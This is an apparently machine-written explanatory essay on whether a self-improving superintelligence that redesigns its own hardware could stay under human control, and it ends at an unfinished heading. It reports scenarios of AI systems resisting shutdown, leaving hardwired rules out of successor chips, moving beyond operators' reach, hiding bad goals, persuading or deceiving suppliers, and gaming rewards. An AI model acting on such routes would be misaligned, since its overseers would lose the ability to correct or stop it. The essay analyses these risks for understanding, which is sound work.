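# Can a self-improving superintelligence stay under human control once it can redesign its own hardware?

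## What do hardware redesign and human control mean here?

Some researchers expect people to lose control of artificial intelligence once machines surpass human intelligence. One version of this argument is that if such a machine could redesign its hardware, the physical machinery it runs on, no safeguard that people had built into it would hold. This is a conjecture, since nobody has built a machine that surpasses human intelligence or a system that redesigns and replaces its own hardware unaided.

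The argument usually starts from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than itself, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

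Good's condition is that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. It must already be docile before it will teach them, so its docility has to come from somewhere else. An article on Gizmodo pointed out that writers who quote the passage almost always leave this condition out. Good also left it out when he restated the claim in his conclusions. His paper opens by saying that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine, but when he tried to estimate the monetary value of one, he added that "the sign is uncertain". He also acknowledged that the human race might become redundant. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

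Most writers now use the word superintelligence for a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in practically every intellectual field. Good's loop is now called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a more capable successor, which designs a still more capable one. A successor may be a changed copy of the old system or a new system on new hardware. A company whose engineers use AI to write some of the code for their next model has automated part of this loop, but people still complete it.

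A mind can be superhuman in two senses. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called a mind "weakly" superhuman if it is roughly a human mind running much faster. A "strongly" superhuman mind would be more than that, though Vinge found it hard to say what. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog. With enough time, people could presumably follow the work of a weakly superhuman mind, but it is much less clear that they could follow that of a strongly superhuman one.

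### From software to factories

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed educating a machine, teaching it "its own construction" and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. He also considered a selfish machine that would not want to design its own replacement, and answered that it could improve itself instead, by becoming larger (in his 1962 version) or by acquiring new equipment (in his 1965 version). Adding equipment is different from redesigning it, however, because a system that acquires more chips of the same type has more capacity but the same design.

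Hardware redesign means that an AI system changes the physical machinery it runs on, by reconfiguring existing circuits, designing new chips or directing their manufacture. Together with ordinary software changes, these make four stages of self-change, which differ widely in how many people have to cooperate.

A system changes its software, but not its chips, when it rewrites its program code or alters its weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. To do this, it needs write access to its own files and enough computing time to test the result, so it depends on the people who run the computers and grant permissions. If it already has those permissions, or steals them, it can make the change without anyone's help.

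Some chips can be rewired after manufacture. The common type, the field-programmable gate array, contains a large grid of small logic blocks, and a configuration file sets what each block computes and how the blocks connect. Loading a new file produces a different circuit on the same silicon. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who expected machines to experiment on themselves, worked with chips of this type. An AI system that redesigns its hardware this way cannot add logic blocks to the chip. It also needs somebody to have installed reconfigurable chips, and it needs the cooperation of whoever controls the computer. Most processors that run today's large AI models have fixed circuits.

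A new chip starts as a description of what the circuit should do. Engineers use specialised software to turn the description into a layout, the exact geometry of every layer of the chip, and AI systems already do some of this work. To turn that file into a working processor, the designer needs the technical rules of a particular factory, a contract with that factory, a lot of money and several months. Somebody then has to package the chips, test them and install them in a data centre. Several firms must agree to all this, but they can agree without understanding the design. A chip factory checks that it can manufacture a layout, and does not ordinarily work out what every part of the circuit is for.

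Running the factories is the most demanding stage. A system that ran them would decide what the production lines make and how, and in the fullest version it would also build and repair the lines. A modern chip factory depends on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, as well as very pure chemicals, steady power and water, and technicians who keep everything working. Suppliers in several countries provide these things. To run the factories without human consent, a system would need robots for the whole chain, or people who take its orders.

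Anyone whose cooperation the system needs can refuse. The system needs few people to change its software but thousands to manufacture new hardware, which is the main reason to distinguish the stages. But people need a reason to refuse, and a supplier has none when a well-paid order comes from what looks like an ordinary company.

### Three things that people call control

The oldest meaning of control in this literature is being able to stop the machine. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes Alan Turing in 1951 on keeping machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". Turing took little comfort from this, since he thought people would still feel greatly humbled. He also wrote in 1951 that we should expect the machines to take control at some stage, according to the timeline in Muehlhauser's (2012) *AI Risk & Opportunity*.

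Being able to direct a system is a larger power than being able to stop it. It means that people can give instructions, correct mistakes and change the task, and the system complies. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers both powers. It describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025).

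People also speak of control when they are content with what a system does unasked. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, describe four types of control that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished. Under explicit control, the system follows orders literally. Under implicit control, it applies common sense to them, and under intention-based control, it works out what the speaker probably wants. Under delegated control, it does what it believes people would approve of, without waiting for an order. Yampolskiy himself says that handing over decisions completely in this way amounts to losing control.

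The philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase "the control problem" is also about outcomes, which a machine could achieve without obeying anyone. *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, Christof Koch's Scientific American review of Bostrom's book, describes the problem as the challenge of engineering superintelligent machines so that the results are safe and beneficial. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under that definition, humanity could be in control of what it cares about without directly controlling any AI system.

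Human control here means that people can stop, correct or redirect the system, and that it complies whether or not it agrees. A broader meaning, which includes people being content with what the system does unasked, is reasonable but would make the question about hardware very hard to ask. That contentment falls under alignment, which means that the system's own goals match what people want of it. A related term is corrigibility, which means that the system accepts correction, shutdown and changes to its goals.

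Alignment and control are separate properties. An aligned system that runs a city's water supply might share the residents' goals of clean water, fair prices and no shortages, and supply excellent water. It would still be uncontrolled if it had moved itself onto machines that no operator could reach, because operators had twice caused an outage by mistake, and nobody could turn it off. A misaligned system in the same job might aim to cut pumping costs, even if that meant letting the water quality slip. It would still be under control if operators watched the readings and overruled it every week, and it obeyed every time.

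Uuk and colleagues would accept only the second half of the example. They hold that alignment with the developers' intentions is sufficient for control, because a perfectly aligned system will remain controllable, but that it is not necessary. The disagreement is about what people want. If the residents want to keep the power to switch the system off, then a system that took the switch away did not fully share their goals. But the residents may never have thought about the switch. Control can also be missing for reasons unrelated to the system's goals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what people need to intervene: enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable means of stopping the activity. A system that doesn't resist could still be too complicated, too fast or too widely spread for people to meet these conditions.

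*Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability* (2026) introduces ControlBench, a test in which current systems trained for alignment could still fail when they received a stop signal or an override. The result does not settle the dispute with Uuk and colleagues, because a system trained for alignment may not be aligned, but it is a reason to test for control separately from alignment.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, from passive loss, in which they do not. Hardware redesign could lead to active loss if a system defeated a safeguard, or to passive loss if people kept approving chip designs they no longer understood. Loss of control also comes in degrees. The report's 2026 edition, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), reserves the term for cases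 where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", which excludes errors that engineers can quickly undo.

### The argument in five premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Machines will surpass people in practically every intellectual field.
2. Such machines can redesign themselves, down to the hardware they run on.
3. They can then remove the rules that people built into them, or leave those rules behind.
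4. People cannot check the redesigns.
5. People cannot raise their own abilities to match.

Therefore no safeguard that people build will keep such machines under human control.

The first premise turns Good's definition into a prediction. The second is a matter of degree, which the four stages can measure. For example, a system that can rewrite its software but has to order its chips from a human-run factory only partly satisfies the second premise.

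The third premise explains why the argument involves hardware. A system with access to its own software can overwrite a rule stored there. Software cannot edit a hardwired rule, which is a constraint built into the physical circuits or fixed architecture, like a chip version of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. But a system that designs its own successor can leave the rule out of the new chip without changing the old one.

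The argument has a gap because its premise is about what machines can do and its conclusion is about what will happen. To close the gap, it must show that machines would have a motive to bring about that outcome or would cause it by accident. Goal preservation, the tendency of a goal-directed agent to keep its present goals when it changes itself, could count for or against the conclusion. An agent would copy the rule into every successor if keeping the rule was one of its goals, but it would have no reason to if it had merely put up with the rule.

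On the fourth premise, Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. If he could not guess them, an inspector might not recognise them either. But checking a design can be easier than producing it. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a design meets a written specification, is one attempt to take advantage of this.

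The fifth premise rules out augmentation, which means raising human mental ability through implants, genetic changes, drugs or close coupling with computers. People sometimes also count whole-brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a particular brain run on a computer, as augmentation. Good described a biological fallback in 1962, writing that if machine intelligence turned out to have an upper limit, the main hope for explosive progress would lie in specially bred men and women.

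The argument fails if any one of its five premises is false, but the premises are not independent. A machine that far surpasses people is also harder to check and to match, so multiplying five separate probabilities would make the argument look weaker than it is. The sections below test each premise in turn and distinguish what people have observed, what they have proved about idealised agents and what remains conjecture.

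## Why do some researchers expect humans to lose control?

Researchers give different reasons why people would lose control of a self-improving machine. Hugo de Garis thought that a machine might accidentally lose its concern for people while experimenting on itself. Others expect a capable machine to treat human interference as an obstacle, or to become too fast and too strange for anyone to supervise. Roman Yampolskiy argues that even an obedient machine would be unsafe. Refuting one of these arguments often doesn't refute the others.

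### Self-experiment with nothing above it

In *The 21st. CENTURY ARTILECT*, De Garis (1990) used the word "artilect", short for artificial intellect, for a machine that might become far more intelligent than people. He wrote the essay in 1989 and expected brain-like computers within one or two human generations. He accepted that people would build machines that were intelligent and completely obedient, but he worried about a machine clever enough to search for new structures for itself, which he called a Darwinian artilect.

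He expected such a machine to surpass people partly because of its hardware. Signals travel at hundreds of metres per second in nerves but at close to the speed of light in electronics, about a million times faster. An artilect could also keep adding and rearranging components, whereas genes fix the architecture of a human brain.

His argument centers on how the machine would determine whether a change was an improvement. If it alters a low-level part, such as its memory, a higher-level part can compare the results and reject a bad change. A still higher part may check that one. But the machine is a finite physical object, so the chain must end in top-level structures that nothing else in the machine evaluates. If the machine alters those, it has no standard left for judging the result.

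Nobody judges the variants in evolution either, and those that survive count as better. De Garis thought it "just possible" that a machine would have to use the same test. But survival only works as a test if failures die, and a machine might have no natural lifespan. A modified offspring might also refuse to let its parent switch it off. De Garis thought the machines could limit their experiments and stagnate, replace old versions with new ones, or leave for space to find more resources.

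Selection for survival does not favor machines that sympathize with humans. De Garis imagined that a change might alter a machine's "moral circuits", and that during a shortage of materials the machines might decide to remove people, the hungriest of the inferior species. He compared this to people killing mosquitoes and cattle. He concluded that people could never be sure the machines would not turn hostile, whatever moral code the first version had, though he did not predict that they would.

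The conclusion that humans will lose control is partly true by definition. De Garis defined an artilect as a machine beyond human control and wrote that a docile machine is not an artilect. This definition leaves open whether anyone will build an artilect.

A more serious objection is that he assumes changes are random, whereas an engineer would choose them. A machine that could redesign itself could use its present top-level structures to judge a proposed replacement before installing it, so it would not need a higher level of structures to do the judging. If it cared about people, it would have a reason to reject a successor that did not. Human designers also choose the goals of the first version. Everitt and Hutter, whom Yampolskiy (2020) quotes in *On Controllability of AI*, call this the one key advantage that humans have.

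One reply is that a machine may be unable to predict how a much more intelligent successor will behave, for the same reason that people cannot. It would then have to build the successor to find out, which brings back de Garis's problem. The other is that engineers who train current AI systems do not write goals into them. They adjust a network's weights until its behaviour scores well, which is closer to breeding an animal than to designing a bridge.

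Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this second point with an analogy on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Humans evolved to enjoy sweet and fatty food, which led their ancestors to eat healthily. Then people invented fast food and Oreos, and a small difference between what evolution selected for and what people wanted became a large one. "You don't get what you train for," he says. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, argue that people will lose control by default if they build superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Their argument assumes that the system's goals are slightly wrong and that its abilities then increase greatly, which hardware redesign could make possible. It does not assume random self-modification.

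A review in Lawfare objects that the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The analogy with evolution does not settle these questions, because it makes it plausible that trained goals will differ from intended ones but not that the difference will be fatal. Unlike evolution, developers can also inspect a failure and retrain the system, but this helps only while people can recover from the failures.

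### Too fast and too strange to supervise

People could also lose control of a machine with no hostile goals if they could not follow what it was doing. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, imagines an AI system that does all the work of building its successor, except that people must keep supplying hardware and approving the steps. They formally have a veto, but the system may argue that the next step is safe, and people who no longer understand the work may let it continue.

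Conitzer compares the engineers overseeing a self-improving AI with a judge who must decide on bail after an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, engineers will find it even harder to contradict a superhuman system about a more capable successor. The redesign may also move too fast for people to review each step.

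One popular response is to have AI systems do the alignment research too. Conitzer welcomes the help but thinks fully automating this research is a contradiction in terms. Building the system that takes over the research would be the last alignment work people did, and they would have to get it right without knowing what it would lead to.

He does not assume that recursive self-improvement will work, since it might fizzle out and leave somewhat better AI. If it does take off, he distinguishes three levels of outcome:

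1. AI becomes a supercharged version of what exists now. It breaks into computers and proves theorems with far more ease, but it affects the physical world only through existing interfaces.
2. AI acts directly in the physical world. It runs factories of robots, perhaps builds new factories and sends out space probes, but it still reasons in terms that people can understand.
3. AI conceives of the world in a fundamentally different way. People see the world changing and cannot grasp what is happening.

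These levels require different safeguards. Better cybersecurity would help against a system confined to computers, and people could still refuse to manufacture its chips. They would lose that power over a system that ran its own factories, although they could still understand its plans. If they could not understand its plans, they could not give it useful instructions, even if it asked for them. Conitzer compares this with asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can tell its owners whether it wants dinner or a walk, but that doesn't help them choose a country.

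A system that doesn't itself act in the physical world could also be incomprehensible. Conitzer mentions the film *Contact*, in which aliens send plans for a device and people build it without understanding the science. A chip factory could make an AI-designed processor in much the same way.

Conitzer doubts some people's claim that human intelligence is universal, so that people can eventually understand anything, however slowly. He imagines an alien that could predict the result of every experiment in Newtonian mechanics but had so little intuition for the subject that it could never conceive of the wheel. Similarly, people might be able to check each prediction about a new chip and still miss what the chip made possible. This is only a thought experiment, and Conitzer says he is not sure that anyone has given much thought to what level of understanding to expect. Even if people can eventually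 understand everything, they may not do so in time to intervene.

### Goals that help with almost any other goal

A machine could be fast and incomprehensible and still do no harm. The argument from instrumental goals is meant to explain why it might do harm. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants for the sake of something else, as most people want money. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists the usual candidates, including self-protection, keeping one's present goals, acquiring resources and self-improvement. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will probably achieve more of it if it keeps running and has more and better hardware, so a rule against redesigning its hardware would hinder it.

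*The Veto Variable* (2026) applies the argument to human override. If a system needs a month to finish a task and people switch it off after two weeks, the task remains unfinished, whatever it is. People who can switch the system off are therefore a risk to almost any goal it has, whether or not it dislikes them.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives an example of how a good goal could turn out badly. A superintelligent system asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours, because that is the fastest way to run medical trials. Thorstad (2026) quotes this example in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* and argues against the reasoning behind it.

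Thorstad separates three claims that people often confuse. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve many goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents would probably pursue power. The strongest is that they would pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. The case for catastrophe depends on the strongest claim, but its defenders mostly argue for the weaker ones. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

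Thorstad also argues that misalignment need not be dangerous, as in a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. The failures researchers have observed are far from catastrophic. One agent, rewarded for minimising the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, started collecting keys and ignoring the chests. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

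That exchange is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do, because a model that can state the moral objection might still ignore it if it had the power to run the trials. Thorstad acknowledges that a system with bad goals might have a reason to hide them. Conitzer mentions recent hacking incidents and reasoning models whose reasoning leads them to disregard their safety training, and he is not sure that anyone clearly anticipated these failures. The failures are still far from an attempt to disempower humanity, so the gap that Thorstad identified remains.

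A more basic objection is that a capable system need not have goals of its own. A program could be superhuman at proving theorems with no preference about whether it runs tomorrow. Thorstad notes, without pursuing the point, that many arguments about power assume that AI agents have goals and optimise them, which may not be true.

Defenders of the argument reply that people will build goal-directed systems because such systems are useful. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this a premise of his version, which Thorstad sets out. A company that wants an AI system to finish a long project will want one that makes plans and works around obstacles. *The Veto Variable* adds that such a system needs no separate desire to survive, because any goal that takes time gives it a reason to avoid being interrupted. But the paper concedes to the philosopher Gallow, a critic of the argument, that a system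 with this incentive won't necessarily act on it. The system could count the interruption as a loss and still accept it because it cared more about obeying.

Mathematicians have proved part of the argument for idealised agents. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that when an environment has certain symmetries, the best strategies for most goals tend to keep options open, and in that sense to seek power. Thorstad argues that neither such theorems nor the informal arguments establish the catastrophic version of the argument. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds an element of truth in the argument but suggests it may have limited use for prediction, since it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals.

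Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, whose behaviour the argument predicts better. A superintelligence that could make its own hardware would come closer to that position than any existing system, so good behaviour in current systems may be weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave.

### Whether an obedient machine would be safe

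Yampolskiy denies an assumption behind the arguments so far, that a machine under human control would at least be safe. He illustrates the four types of control with a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under intention-based control, which he calls aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because it believes a workout would be good for them.

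As a self-driving car relies more on its own judgement, its passenger has more protection from bad orders but less say over the journey. Yampolskiy thinks the same holds for superintelligence, writing that "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both." People in control can give mistaken, contradictory or malicious orders, and a machine that overrules those orders is no longer under their control.

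He offers a proof that safety and control cannot both hold with complete certainty. He argues against explicit control with a paradox, in which a machine ordered to "Disobey!" violates the order whether it obeys or refuses. Against delegated control, he considers a superintelligent adviser that does what people would want if they were wiser. He argues that an adviser with the same values as people would not be very useful, while one with different values would have to impose them on people or change people until they agreed. He treats the other two types as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control.

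The paradox Yampolskiy uses shows only that no machine can carry out every sentence phrased as an order. Human control does not require that, since a machine could answer that "Disobey!" makes no sense and still shut down when told to. The argument about the adviser rests on a confusion between values and knowledge. A doctor can share a patient's wish to get well and still be useful because she knows more medicine.

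Yampolskiy also sets the standard at 100 per cent certainty. He accepts that a compromise could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk, but the proof does not address how large that risk is, which is what would then matter. Tamlyn Hunt raised the issue with Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, for the Scientific American article *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. Leike answered that nothing in the real world is perfect, only "good enough" or "not good enough". Hunt thinks no imperfect safeguard could be good enough, because a superintelligence would exploit any hole in it. Yampolskiy is less absolute, and told Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of success from 1 per cent to perhaps 2 per cent.

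The strongest part of Yampolskiy's argument is about who has control. If anyone can direct a superintelligence, a malicious person can. If the machine refuses malicious orders, it has to judge the people giving orders, and it will sometimes refuse legitimate ones. Restricting control to a few trusted people reduces this problem, but everyone else then depends on them.

Yudkowsky is also a pessimist, but his pessimism does not depend on control being impossible. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he criticised people who declare safe AI impossible because a powerful AI could modify its source code to break any constraint. This is the software version of the claim that no safeguard could survive hardware redesign. Yudkowsky replied that such a claim covers every possible design for a mind, so a single counterexample would refute it. He also said that he would feel very relaxed about humanity's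 chances of eventually solving the problem if it had 200 years and no penalty for failing. He is pessimistic because of the time available and the consequences of failure.

### Intelligence is not power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise of most of these arguments. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that what matters is power, the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another such tool, so they argue that it should be compared with people who are using AI.

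Narayanan and Kapoor see two steps between capability and disaster. Greater capability may give AI systems more power, and powerful systems may then escape human control. Researchers who worry about superintelligence mostly assume that the first step will happen and try to prevent the second by aligning the system. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first by limiting what even a very capable system has permission to do.

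Narayanan and Kapoor have many methods in mind, most of them from ordinary engineering. Designers can limit a system to the resources its task requires, make its actions reversible, and add circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. Auditors can examine it before release. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because either that person would start approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor would win. In a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they write that control without alignment is possible and does not even seem particularly hard.

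The guide also says of recursive self-improvement that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own technical design. This is a good objection to the idea that a system could move quickly from software to factories. A system with a brilliant chip design still needs a factory to make the chip, and improving the design won't provide one.

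Scott Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He and his colleagues expect AI to begin recursive self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, and think the resulting models will be so capable that present judgements about what AI cannot do will no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this misses their point, because the obstacles they have in mind are external. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another critic, oliviahelens, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies.

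External limits depend on people continuing to enforce them. A factory owner can refuse an AI system's order for chips, but a system that could persuade, pay or deceive the owner would get them anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about control rests partly on their prediction that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They say control would be more tractable if fears of superhuman persuasion proved unfounded. They also exclude military AI from their analysis, whereas de Garis expected military rivalry to drive the development of artilects.

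Narayanan and Kapoor only partly answer the question about superintelligence, because they mainly reject the premise that machines will far surpass people. They regard superintelligence as incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and say that they do not know what will come after the advanced AI they describe. Their methods may therefore not work on a machine that did far surpass people. The two camps state their differences in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk. *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, predicts that AI will radically transform the world within a decade, possibly with superintelligence and nanofactories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual economic growth like that from earlier technologies.

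### Not taking the step yet

Most people who expect a loss of control recommend against starting the process yet. Hunt calls for a global pause in developing the most advanced AI models. De Garis discussed a moratorium in 1989 but doubted that countries could enforce one without some form of world government. He predicted that military powers would refuse to stop for fear that the other side would build smarter soldier robots.

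It is harder to agree on when the pause should end. In October 2026, Conitzer attended an event organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where his working group tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would make sense. One person withdrew because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from reducing cyber vulnerabilities to preventing the AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the conditions varied so much because people were imagining different outcomes. He wants people to have a clear way of thinking about those outcomes before anyone begins recursive self-improvement.

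Some people at the event called the situation a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead although both would be better off if neither did. Conitzer tested this with a simple game. Two players, who could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains 1, but each process causes an expected damage of *r* to each player. If the risks add up, two processes cause an expected damage of 2*r* to each player. If the risk is shared, because either every such process is disastrous or none is, the expected damage stays at *r*.

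| Risk | Both start | Only one starts | Neither starts | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1/4, added | 1/2 each | 3/4 for the starter, −1/4 for the other | 0 each | Start, and both gain |
| *r* = 3/4, added | −1/2 each | 1/4 for the starter, −3/4 for the other | 0 each | Start, and both lose |
| *r* = 3/2, added | −2 each | −1/2 for the starter, −3/2 for the other | 0 each | Do not start |
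| *r* = 3/2, shared | −1/2 each | −1/2 for the starter, −3/2 for the other | 0 each | Do what the other player does |

When the two players' risks are added together, starting changes a player's own result by 1 − *r*, whatever the other player does. At *r* = 3/4 this is a gain of 1/4, so both players start, and each ends up with −1/2 instead of the 0 they would have had if neither had started. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it occurs only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. At *r* = 1/4 both players gain from going ahead, and at *r* = 3/2 a player who starts loses 1/2, so neither has a reason to start even if the other already has.

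Shared risk changes the last case. If the other player has not started, a player at *r* = 3/2 does better to wait, because 0 is better than −1/2. If the other player has started, the danger exists anyway, and joining in gives −1/2 instead of −3/2. It is therefore stable for both players to wait, but also for both to start. This is a coordination problem, because each player does better to wait only if they are confident that the other will too. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between added and shared risk. At *r* = 3/2, the coordination problem remains even if a second process adds half as much damage as the first.

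Conitzer compares the shared-risk game to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark, since a flammable house will burn down anyway. He suggests they might have got into this situation gradually, by lighting tiny candles for years without a fire until the shops sold only large ones. AI companies may likewise be used to pushing ahead because their earlier systems were less dangerous.

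The game leaves out disagreement about the risk, which may be the hardest part. Suppose the players share the risk, but one believes *r* is 1/4 and the other believes it is 3/2. The optimist will start whatever the other player does, and the pessimist, knowing this, will do better to start too. An agreement to wait therefore has to persuade or bind the player who sees the least danger. The players also need to agree on what counts as starting, and Conitzer notes that there may be no sharp line unless people define one.

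Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in 2026. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Conitzer reports. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 458* (2026) that it would be "hubris or insanity" to think that building this technology was without risk. But he called it one of the best ways for humanity to advance. He also said that people might soon build a system smart enough to develop its own successor.

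Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro also wrote a post for Anthropic, *When AI Builds Itself*, which encourages people to work out how to slow down or pause the technology. In the passages that Conitzer quotes, they expect ordinary bottlenecks to limit how quickly most people feel the effects of recursive self-improvement. For example, a drug trial that has to follow patients for decades will still take decades. Clark and Favaro seem to put *r* much lower than Coxon does, but they too want a way to slow down.

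## How much of their own hardware can AI systems design today?

AI systems now do some of the work at almost every step of chip design, and in a few recent projects they carried out most of the steps consecutively. People still decided what to build in these projects, and factories run by people made any chips that were produced. The argument's second premise, that machines can redesign themselves down to the hardware, is therefore partly true of design but not yet of any later step.

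### How a chip is made

People begin designing a chip by writing a specification, which states what it must do and sets targets for its speed, power use and cost. Architects then choose the architecture, meaning the chip's main units, the way data moves between them and the instructions the chip accepts. AI systems have begun to propose architectures, but people still make this choice for commercial chips.

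Engineers next turn the architecture into a logic description in a language such as Verilog, which looks like software but describes circuits that all operate at the same time. Language models can now write much of this description. Verification then checks that the logic matches the specification, mostly by simulating the design on test programs. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) cites estimates that verification takes over half of total spending, because one attempt at manufacture can cost tens of millions of dollars and bugs are expensive to fix afterwards. AI agents can write the tests, run them and trace the failures, but people define correct behaviour and decide when the chip has passed enough tests.

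To produce a chip's physical layout, specialised software converts the logic into a network of small circuits, positions them and routes the wires between them. Engineers repeat this until the chip meets its targets. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, the main suppliers of this software added machine learning in the early 2020s, but engineers still ran the tools and decided what to try next. Newer AI agents operate several tools themselves, read the results and try again. ETN's *Voiko piirin suunnitella kokonaan tekoälyllä?* explains that they still depend on those tools.

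The finished layout is a file, usually in GDSII format. Sending it to the factory is called tape-out, a step that people approve because they have to pay for it. The factory prints the layers onto a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into chips. Packaging connects each chip to the outside, often with memory beside it, and testing screens out the faulty ones. Factories use machine learning for narrow jobs such as spotting defects, but people run the production lines, and the customer's engineers decide whether the first samples are good enough. Krishna and colleagues estimate that bringing a leading-edge design to market costs well over $400 million and takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months.

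### Placing the blocks

Google's AlphaChip, the best-known AI system in this field, does one job within physical layout. It positions macros, the large blocks of a chip such as memory arrays. It divides the chip's surface into a grid and places the macros one at a time, after which another program arranges the smaller circuits around them. The result gets a score based on wire length, circuit density and wiring congestion. Through reinforcement learning, AlphaChip shifts over many attempts towards placements that score better. The score stands in for speed and power use, which engineers can't measure until they have routed the wires.

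Google's researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that their AI method, now called AlphaChip, took under six hours to produce chip layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that it had used AlphaChip in three generations of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Ricursive Intelligence (2026), which AlphaChip's co-creators Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini founded, now claims that four generations have used it.

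Other researchers dispute that AlphaChip improves on older methods. The main rival is simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a layout and gradually accepts fewer of those that make it worse. Researchers inside Google claimed in 2022 that annealing did better, and an outside group then reached a similar conclusion. Goldie and her colleagues replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Google had published the code and that a second Google team had replicated the results. Goldie's group also objected that the outside group had skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip trains on other chips, and had used too little computing power and outdated chip technology.

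The outside group repeated its tests to meet these objections. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues used Google's pre-trained version of AlphaChip, doubled the recommended amount of training and added designs in 7-nanometre technology. They judged the results with a commercial layout tool instead of AlphaChip's score. Annealing and human experts still did better, with far less computing.

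The two sides also disagree about whether the code is open. Google published the code for the learning method but supplied some surrounding parts only as compiled programs, which outsiders can run but not read. Cheng and colleagues add that the original data is still not fully available. A replication by another team at Google is weaker evidence than an independent one. Google's use of AlphaChip shows that its layouts were good enough to manufacture, but not that they were better than the alternatives.

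Who is right matters little to the argument about self-redesign, because annealing is also automatic, so software can do this job either way. But if Cheng and colleagues are right, the most famous example of AI chip design has not surpassed human experts even at its one task.

### A processor from 219 words

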